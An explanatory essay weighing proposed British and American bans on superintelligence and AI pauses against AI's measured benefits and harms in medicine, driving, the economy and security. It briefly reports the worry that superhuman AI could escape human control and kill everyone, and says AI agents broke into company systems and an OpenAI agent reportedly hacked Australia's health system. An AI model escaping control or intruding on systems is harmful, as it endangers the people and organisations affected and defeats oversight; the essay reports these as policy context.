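# Should AI development be banned? The arguments and how to weigh them

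## What would be banned, and who is asking for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that once required human thought, such as reading an X-ray, translating a letter or proving a theorem. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build general-purpose systems whose abilities have grown fast since the early 2020s, and some people now want the law to stop this development. A few of them want to ban all AI development, but most would ban only AI above some level of ability.

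The gravest reason supporters give for a ban is that systems more capable than people might escape human control and kill everyone. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sponsors the American bill, told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that the future of the human race was his greatest concern, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. He also spoke of lost jobs, privacy and the stability of democracy. Opponents reply that AI already does much good and may do far more, and that these gains outweigh the objections. Some of them argue that the more AI achieves, the weaker the case for stopping it becomes. Supporters respond that an achievement shows what a system can do, but not how it works or how it will fail.

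In the same speech, Sanders said that he was no Luddite and that AI could help health care and scientific research. He wants to stop a particular kind of AI, so anyone judging his proposal, or a rival one, has to start with what it would ban.

Developers make a modern AI system by training a model. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside a program until the program's output fits a vast number of examples. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, although each of the bills defines it in its own way. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. An existential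 catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

A total ban would forbid developing AI of any kind. A superintelligence ban would apply only to developing AI beyond a stated level of ability or danger. A pause would halt development until a set date or until set conditions are met.

### From a total ban to a six-month pause

Erik Hoel, an American neuroscientist and writer, proposed in a 2021 essay that governments outlaw AI research much as they outlaw making human-animal hybrids. An essay on the website Resilience in October 2026 also called for all AI to stop. Under a total ban, lawmakers would not have to separate safe systems from dangerous ones, but they would still have to separate AI from other software. The draft British bill defines an "AI system" as anything that can adapt its behaviour to its inputs in ways its developers did not fully specify. A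 ban on everything that fits this definition would cover many spam filters and the software that helps radiologists read mammograms.

Few campaigners go so far. Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area protest group whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban on AI that equals or surpasses people in general ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a worldwide halt under a treaty, and their institute has drafted an international agreement for one. PauseAI, a campaign begun in the Netherlands in 2023, asks for an international halt to training the most powerful general systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic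 control.

The best-known and most modest request for a pause was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the letter in a March 2026 draft bill that would instead impose a moratorium on building new AI data centers.

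The same draft quotes the institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that the work will proceed safely and controllably, and the public must strongly support it. The statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree or how much support counts as strong. A government that adopted it would have to define both tests, and its definitions might turn the prohibition into a long pause or a permanent ban.

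Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research underlies modern AI, signed the statement. Other signatories came from both American parties and the military. Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When Sanders later introduced his bill, some of the people building the technology spoke in support. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. The Los Angeles Times published both statements in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial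 superintelligence*, an Associated Press report.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for such laws, calls it the first of its kind in the world. ControlAI wrote the text with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

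ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to neutralise, circumvent, subvert or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition includes no measure of intelligence. The bill that Sobel introduced has practically the same definition, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The more detailed provisions below come from the draft.

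This test does not depend on intent. A system that obeyed every instruction would still qualify if it gave whoever commanded it the means to defeat the police or the army. Without an actual attack as evidence, a prosecutor would struggle to prove to a jury that a system *could* overcome the state's defences. In practice, the draft would therefore rely mostly on its rules on precursors, meaning the resources, skills and research that bring superintelligence closer.

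Compute is one precursor, and the Home Secretary could require large suppliers to keep a register of their customers, recording how much compute each receives and, if the supplier knows, what it is for. Four abilities of AI systems are also precursors: breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring enough money to buy infrastructure or staff, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An ability counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction. The last precursor is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI without a person approving each main stage in advance. Pursuing such research would itself be an offence.

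These rules also cover AI well short of superintelligence. Under the draft, anyone who sets out to materially improve one of the four abilities is facilitating the development of superintelligence, which carries a sentence of up to life imprisonment. If someone improves one unintentionally, the work is presumed to have carried a substantial risk, and they commit the offence if a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would not have done it.

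Suppose a company trains a model to attack banks' software so that the banks can fix the flaws. If the company aims to make the model markedly better at breaking in without human help, it could not defend itself by citing the intended benefit, a voluntary safety code, or the wider research that the training was part of. Developers would also have to take precautions prescribed by the Home Secretary, such as filtering training data and watching for harmless skills that carry over into dangerous ones. Programming is an obvious candidate, since a model that writes better code will often be better at attacking code.

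A guilty company would pay a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would order the destruction of its models, data and code unless investigators needed them as evidence. The offences bind the Crown, so the armed forces are not exempt. Individuals have a defence only if they can show that they did not intend to take part in forbidden work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The Home Secretary must also set up a scheme that lets people report accidents without fear of being charged. The draft does not cover work carried out wholly abroad, so it obliges the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement.

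If a precursor skill in a company's system approaches a level that threatens national security, the Home Secretary may order the company to stop an activity for up to six months, even if it has committed no offence. The Home Secretary may renew the order after explaining the reasons to Parliament.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. By the time they introduced the bill on 23 September, their account of what it would ban had changed.

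An early summary from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term "superintelligence" to any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A system also qualified if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The sponsors' release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, defines superintelligence more narrowly, as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

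Every change narrows the ban. It no longer covers a system that only equals people. A "broad range" of tasks might be a few dozen out of thousands, whereas "most domains" means more than half, however one counts them. The ban also no longer covers a system that merely undermines the government, or one that would need only an easy modification to qualify. The last omission matters because a company can release a model with some abilities switched off, and a customer may be able to switch them on again.

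However, the press release is shorter than the bill, and a court would apply the bill. The Associated Press, which received the legislation before its introduction, also reported a definition based on exceeding human ability, so the bill probably no longer included "match". The release is weaker evidence about the modification clause, since its writers may have left out that detail.

Neither version makes clear whose performance counts as human. A model that writes competent legal memos, programs and lab protocols may already outperform the average adult at most written work. Outperforming the best specialist in each field is much harder, and only that standard comes close to what most writers mean by superintelligence.

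Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has rules and review procedures in place. The pause has no end date, so its length would depend on how fast Congress and the president could staff the department. It would apply to systems whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Al Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above the same threshold pose a systemic risk. The threshold is not high by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice as many operations.

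Once the pause ended, developers of qualifying models would need federal authorization to build them and approval to deploy them. The department could order a dangerous system off the internet or have it disabled. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would forbid acquiring and distributing superintelligence as well as developing and deploying it. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also propose a "corporate death penalty", under which, according to Tom's Guide, a company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved.

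### Four systems under each definition

The table compares the definitions by applying them to software that looks for cancer in mammograms, a driverless car, a frontier model of late 2026 and a hypothetical superintelligence. The last column covers the rules that apply to AI short of superintelligence.

| System | British definition | US summary, early September | US release, 23 September | US pause and British precursor rules |
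|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-screening reader | No | No | No | No |
| Driverless car | No | No | No | No, unless training passes 10²⁵ operations |
| Current frontier model | Probably not | Arguably yes | Depends on whose ability counts as "human" | Yes, for most work on a successor |
| Hypothetical superintelligence | Yes, if a court accepts the proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cancer reader may outperform every radiologist and still fall outside all of the definitions, because its one skill gives it no means of defeating an army. The driverless car also falls outside them, with two possible exceptions. The American pause uses a threshold in arithmetic operations that applies whatever a system is for, so it could cover a car company that trained a large enough driving model. The British list of dangerous technologies includes vehicles capable of causing physical harm, so designing one without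 human direction could count as a precursor skill, although driving one does not.

Frontier models are hard to classify. In 2026 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of real companies. Sanders told the Senate that an OpenAI agent had also hacked Australia's health care system. Breaking into a company or a hospital network falls well short of disabling a state's security forces, so the British definition probably does not apply yet, although "circumvent" could be read broadly. A prosecutor would have a good case under the American summary of early September, which required only that a system equal ordinary human performance over a broad range of tasks, as frontier models do. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a model that met the definition could not return when the pause ended.

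The later wording reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published two months after the bill's introduction, argues that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The release of 23 September lends this some support. In it, Sanders and Casar wrote that AI models can already hack into computers, create viruses never seen before and automate research to build smarter AI, and Casar said the bill would immediately halt such dangerous capabilities. But the bill treats dangerous capabilities and superintelligence differently. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from a model and the destruction of superintelligence itself. Tom's Guide also concluded that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

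Every definition covers a hypothetical superintelligence, as intended, but on different grounds. A system that could paralyse a country's police and army through their computers, but do nothing else well, would meet the British definition. It would not meet the American test of general ability, so a prosecutor in Washington would have to show that it could overthrow the government or disempower humanity. A system that outdoes people in most domains but runs on a computer with no connection to the outside world would meet the American test, but a British court would have to decide whether a system that cannot reach the army "can" defeat it.

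### Objections to the wording, and the supporters' reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, opposed the American bill the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objected to a ban that is permanent and unilateral. He liked much of the proposal, though, and repeated his call for a federal AI agency. He also allowed that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, until there are much better ideas about regulation and alignment.

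He was writing twenty days before the bill was introduced, when the "match or exceed" wording was current, so the later definition partly answers any complaint that the ban is too broad. It does not address the ban's permanence. The Statement on Superintelligence includes conditions for lifting its prohibition, but Congress would have to pass another law to lift the American one, however good the science of alignment became. The bill only partly addresses concerns about unilateral action. It would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but American developers would have to stop whether or not anyone else agreed.

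Miotti separately argues for a permanent ban, saying that slowing down would not reduce the risk of extinction because superintelligence would still be built eventually. He also insists that a ban need not restrict AI in general, which he calls vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. ControlAI has given congressional offices its own draft, which would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue. Miotti wants the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill and sees little use in its pause, whereas Marcus could accept the pause without the ban.

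His argument against slowing down is too quick. Delay would reduce the risk if researchers could use the extra years to learn how to align a superintelligence, which is the purpose of Marcus's pause. Miotti's assurance about other AI is also hard to reconcile with the British draft that his group wrote. Companies could keep building translation software and tools that detect cancer. But makers of general-purpose models sell improvement across the board, which will tend to make the models better at hacking and persuasion too.

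Sam Raus (2026) makes that point in opposing a ban in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence has no agreed technical or legal definition, and that a broad ban would stop AI models from improving altogether. He would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, and amend them where they fall short. The bills do contain definitions, so his first objection is better understood as a criticism that they are vague, and the example of the frontier model supports this criticism. His second objection is overstated, since neither bill would hinder improvements to a narrow medical system. For frontier models, though, it would be close to true, at least while the American pause lasted or if British regulators read "material improvement" strictly.

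### Where the bills stand

Neither bill is law, and the British one has little chance of becoming law. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which a member of Parliament brings without government backing, and few of those pass. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was set for 13 November, and rated further progress unlikely. That debate probably never happened, because five days after that date *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described an upcoming debate, to be opened by Lake, a Plaid Cymru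 MP, as the first of its kind.

The Senate and House versions of the American bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are still in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). His speech of 2 December came shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company was halting development of its most advanced models.

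The bill should have a better chance in the new Congress. The Associated Press gave it long odds in September, when Republicans controlled both chambers, but Landes reports that Democrats won both in the November midterms. One Democrat, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, has since called for the pause, the regulator and the permanent ban. Democrats would still have to agree among themselves, and President Trump, who has resisted calls for tighter federal oversight, could veto whatever they passed.

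Public opinion is harder to read than either side suggests. In his speech, Sanders cited polls in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their communities and 81% thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* repeats these figures. Neither question mentions a ban. A person can want stricter rules for chatbots and no limit on research, or object to a data center because of its noise.

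Sanders also said that 46 of 47 communities had voted to halt or limit data center construction. Landes gives a lower count, with about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45 on the ballot. These were decisions about land and electricity, and Landes says voters were mostly worried about utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

A more direct survey, which the Future of Life Institute released with its statement in October 2025, found that 64% of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI at least until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute was campaigning for that position, so the result should be treated with some caution. The 64% also includes both people who would never allow superintelligence and people who would allow it after good enough tests, so Marcus and Miotti could each cite it as support. To tell those groups apart, a pollster would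 have to ask the same respondents to choose between a total ban, a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause with conditions and a slowdown.

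## Counting the good and harm AI does now

Opponents of a ban often start with benefits AI already provides, such as detecting cancers early and preventing car crashes. How much these benefits should count against a particular ban depends on their size and on whether that ban would end them.

Suppose doctors using an AI system diagnose 1,000 patients correctly in a year. If they would have got 950 of those right without it, the system's contribution is 50 correct diagnoses, or less if it also raised false alarms. A fair account therefore compares what happened with what would have happened without the AI, which researchers call the counterfactual. A randomized trial does this well because it assigns patients by chance to care with or without the system, so the two groups should be alike in everything else.

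A good test result does not by itself benefit anyone. Hospitals may never buy the system, doctors may ignore its advice, or the patients may differ from those in the test. Counting harms also requires estimating what would have happened without AI. If a thief uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email that he would otherwise have written himself, that email is not an additional fraud caused by AI, though the chatbot may have let him send a thousand more.

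### Diagnosis

Microsoft published the most striking recent medical result in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), runs several copies of a general language model as if they were doctors conferring over a patient. The system starts with only the patient's first complaint, then lists possible diagnoses, asks questions and orders tests, each with an estimated price, until it settles on one diagnosis.

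The researchers tried Microsoft's diagnostic AI on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it was right 83.2% of the time. Generalist physicians, who could consult reference works, were right 36.1% of the time. On 325 more ordinary cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The tests the system ordered would have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

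Patients are unlikely to gain close to 47 percentage points. Every case was simulated, with no patient to examine or reassure. The physicians also worked alone, whereas hospitals usually pass such hard cases to specialists or a team. Microsoft did not test its system against either, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. The emergency cases, where the gap was 33 points, are a better guide to everyday medicine.

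Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5, a general model that OpenAI released in 2025, scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt, at an estimated $8,400 per case. Microsoft's coordinating software added about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000 per case. The software made no significant difference to accuracy or cost on the emergency cases.

A team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to testing AI in real care by giving an OpenAI reasoning model the records of emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case it correctly suggested that lupus, an autoimmune disease, had caused a patient's heart inflammation. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the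 model's answers could not have helped or hurt them.

Between April and November 2025, 98 patients at a Boston primary care practice described a new health problem in writing to AMIE, Google's experimental chatbot, before seeing their own clinician. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the doctors never needed to, although they flagged one invented piece of information and clarified clinical points in five conversations.

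AMIE listed the clinicians' eventual diagnosis first in 56% of cases and among its first seven suggestions in 90%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026). AMIE could not examine patients or see their full medical records, so its 56% is not directly comparable to MAI-DxO's 83%. Only the 56% comes from real patients, though. Physicians wrote more practical and cost-effective treatment plans than AMIE did. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether using AMIE improved anyone's health.

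*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists trials in which general models equalled or beat clinicians at selected tasks. According to the comment, most of these trials used simulated or tidied-up cases and do not establish that the models are safe or effective in real care.

### Breast-cancer screening

The evidence is much better for a narrower system that reads mammograms. In 2021 and 2022, Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening supported by AI. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

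The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screening. They tend to be aggressive, and a good screening programme has few of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

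Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 against 93. The difference could easily be chance, because the trial's margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly passed that test.

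Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance would rarely produce. About 1.5% of healthy women in each group got a false alarm. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, which is probably the trial's best-established benefit, since breast radiologists are scarce and screening got no worse.

Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the raw counts, which make the sensitivity result harder to interpret. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI caught 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Many of the remaining 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, so AI led to an earlier diagnosis. Others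 may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them exposed women to treatment they did not need. Harmless cancers also raise the sensitivity figure, because each one counts as a detected cancer. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many were harmless, or whether fewer women will die.

Many Swedish regions have begun using the method anyway, but its benefit may not extend to every country. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian radiology AI company, told Telegraph India that his country has no national screening programme and that image quality varies enormously between a Mumbai hospital and a rural one. He wants any system validated on the machines that Indian hospitals have.

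A newer Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to pick out women with a clear mammogram but a high risk of cancer. Those who then had an MRI scan had less than a fifth as many "early detection failures" as those who did not, according to Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. AI had flagged the women in both groups, so the comparison measures what the MRI added. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would have to compare it with another way of choosing whom to scan.

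### Driverless cars

Nobody has run a randomized trial of driverless cars, so researchers compare their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, did this for Waymo, the Google sister company that runs robotaxis. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

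Self-driving car companies must report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so for the comparison, the institute's researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles with no human driver. At the human rate, they would have had about 200.

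Another team might have sorted the crashes differently. People also fail to report about half of all their crashes and a third of those with injuries, so police records make human drivers look safer than they are, which probably biases the comparison against Waymo. But the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little.

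Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover more than four times the distance. Waymo (2026) reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 94% fewer with a serious or fatal one, over more than 220 million miles to the end of March 2026. The injury figure is reassuringly close to the institute's, though both calculations depend on mileage that Waymo supplies. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) explains how the company builds its human benchmarks from state mileage data and police-reported crashes.

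On Waymo's online dashboard, the 94% reduction amounts to 47 fewer serious crashes, or about three where human drivers would have had 50. That is a real benefit to a few dozen people and their families. It is too early to compare deaths, because Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every person killed, so only two or three deaths would normally be expected in 220 million miles. These results also cover only Waymo. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot work out how often their cars crash.

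### Output, productivity and the recession claim

AI's effect on the economy as a whole is harder to isolate. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the United States with and without the boom in data-center construction. He estimated that the construction has raised American output by only about 0.3%. Together with the accompanying rise in share prices, it has raised output by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. In a $31 trillion economy, 0.6% is around $190 billion a year.

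AI investment adds little to measured American growth because the United States imports most of the equipment. Gross domestic product, the usual measure of output, counts only what a country produces at home. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* gives the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which adds about $500 to American output. Roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data center is for computers and components, many of them made in Asia. Some economists had credited AI with as much as 92% of American growth in 2025, but Goldman Sachs, after allowing for imports, put the contribution of AI investment at "basically zero".

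Even the $190 billion doesn't show that AI is useful, because builders and electricians would earn the same wages putting up data centers that nobody used. The better test is productivity, or how much people produce per hour of work. Furman sees only "debatable and not large" signs that AI has raised it, and his simulation leaves them out. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, similarly judged that AI's effect on productivity was small so far and that the recent pickup probably had causes older than generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

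But these statistics leave out some of what matters most. Preventing a car crash can even reduce output slightly, because nobody pays for repairs or hospital care.

Some people think the economy now depends on the boom, even though its effect is small. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in November 2026, Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, left a question for Bernie Sanders, asking whether he knew that stopping all AI data centers tomorrow would put the country into an immediate recession. Sanders answered, "Maybe they should have thought about that" before spending so much on a technology whose own leaders say they don't know where it is going. He added that he was well aware of AI's effect on the economy.

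Townhall (2026), a conservative site, reported this as an admission that Sanders' moratorium on data centers would cause a recession. Sanders did not quite say that in the words it quotes. He agreed that AI has a significant effect on the economy but did not comment on the forecast. As the podcast worded it, Eisman's question was about stopping data centers, but by his own account he had written about stopping their construction, which is what Sanders' moratorium would do. Shutting down existing data centers would do far more damage, because businesses would lose services they use every day.

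Furman's model allows a rough check on the construction version. He says his model implies that if the building stopped and the AI gains in share prices vanished, output would fall by about as much as the boom had raised it, but faster. An economy growing at 2% a year adds about 0.5% each quarter. If the boom's whole 0.6% disappeared in one quarter, output would shrink by about 0.1% and then start growing again from a lower level. Spread over a year, the same loss would slow growth to 1.4%. Economists generally call a downturn a recession only if activity falls across the economy for more than a few months, so neither case would qualify.

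Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* supports the lower estimate. In the first quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 2%, and spending on computers appeared to account for 1.7 points of that. After subtracting imports, Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found that it accounted for only 0.4 points. If data-center building stopped, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the loss.

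A recession is still possible. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, says AI could be holding the economy up through investment and through extra spending by people whose shares have risen. In a panic, shares could lose much more than AI had added to them, and banks might stop lending even to sound companies. Furman himself stresses that his is just one model. Stopping would also cost more as the boom grows. Morgan Stanley expects the five largest builders to spend $1.1 trillion in 2027, or 3.3% of American output. Eisman's "immediately" therefore goes further than the estimates do, but a sudden halt would still put other people's jobs at risk.

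Sanders' reply is weak because, although the companies should perhaps have foreseen a ban, an electrician who loses a job in Ohio did not decide to invest in AI. A better defence would be that the boom may end in a crash even without a ban, so a halt might only bring the loss forward. He could also argue that a temporary recession is worth accepting to avoid human extinction, although the strength of that argument depends on how likely extinction is.

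### Measured harms

AI has also helped people who attack computer systems. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre found no new methods, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them.

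Judging by figures from Japan, the rise may be large. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day. Investigators think many of the new breaches involved AI, but nobody has published a count of how many would have happened without it.

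Layoffs are a harm that companies themselves attribute to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of these layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The true effect could be smaller, since executives may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales. It could also be larger, because the count leaves out people whom companies would have hired if chatbots weren't doing the work. Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed.

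Goldman also estimates that construction tied to data centers employs 319,000 more people than past trends would predict. Subtracting the jobs lost from the jobs gained wouldn't show that AI is good for workers, because a laid-off graphic designer in Chicago can't easily become an electrician in Texas, and the construction jobs will end once the data centers are built.

AI companies have bought so many memory chips that chip prices have risen, and Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's blog, finds that the increase is now reaching consumer electronics. As a result, even people who never use AI may pay more for a laptop.

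Chatbots also gave wrong information about voting before the American midterm elections in November 2026. Testers for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off. The non-profit says it got similar results on Claude's ordinary website.

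An error rate measures how unreliable the chatbots were, not how many votes they prevented. Nobody knows how many people missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place because a chatbot misinformed them. Without the chatbots, some people would have found the right answer on their county's website, and others would have got a wrong answer from a neighbour.

### What each ban would take away

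The table sorts these effects by whether they come from specialized systems, which do one job, or general models, which do many. The halt in the table stops all new AI development but leaves existing systems running, while the total ban also ends their use.

| Effect | System behind it | Total ban | Halt to new development | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported breast screening | Specialized | Lost | Kept, without upgrades | Kept |
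| Fewer crashes with Waymo's cars | Specialized | Lost | Kept where the cars already run | Kept |
| Help with diagnosis | Today's general models | Lost | Kept at today's level | Kept, unless the law's definition covers the model |
| Output from data-center building | Today's models and bets on future ones | Lost | Largely lost | Partly lost |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Mostly today's general models | Fewer, but not ended | Continue | Continue |
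| Layoffs attributed to AI | Mostly today's general models | Largely ended | Continue, perhaps more slowly | Continue |
| Wrong answers to voters | Today's general models | Largely ended | Continue | Continue |
| Cures not yet discovered | Partly models not yet built | Those needing AI lost | Those needing new models lost | Those needing superintelligence lost |

A total ban would do the most certain damage. Swedish radiologists who use AI do 56 readings for every 100 under the old system, so without it they would have to do 79% more readings to screen the same number of women. Waymo's passengers would return to human drivers, who have about five times as many injury crashes per mile. In exchange, chatbots would stop misinforming voters and companies would lose one reason to lay people off. The benefit for computer security would be smaller, because attackers already have copies of open models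 and would be the least likely to delete them.

A halt to new development would preserve nearly everything researchers have measured. GPT-5 already exists and scored 78.9% on Microsoft's hard cases by itself, so hospitals could spend years learning to use it safely without anyone training a successor. Most of the possible gain from driverless cars would also come from putting more of them on the road. Nearly 40,000 people die on American roads in a typical year, and Waymo operates in only a few cities.

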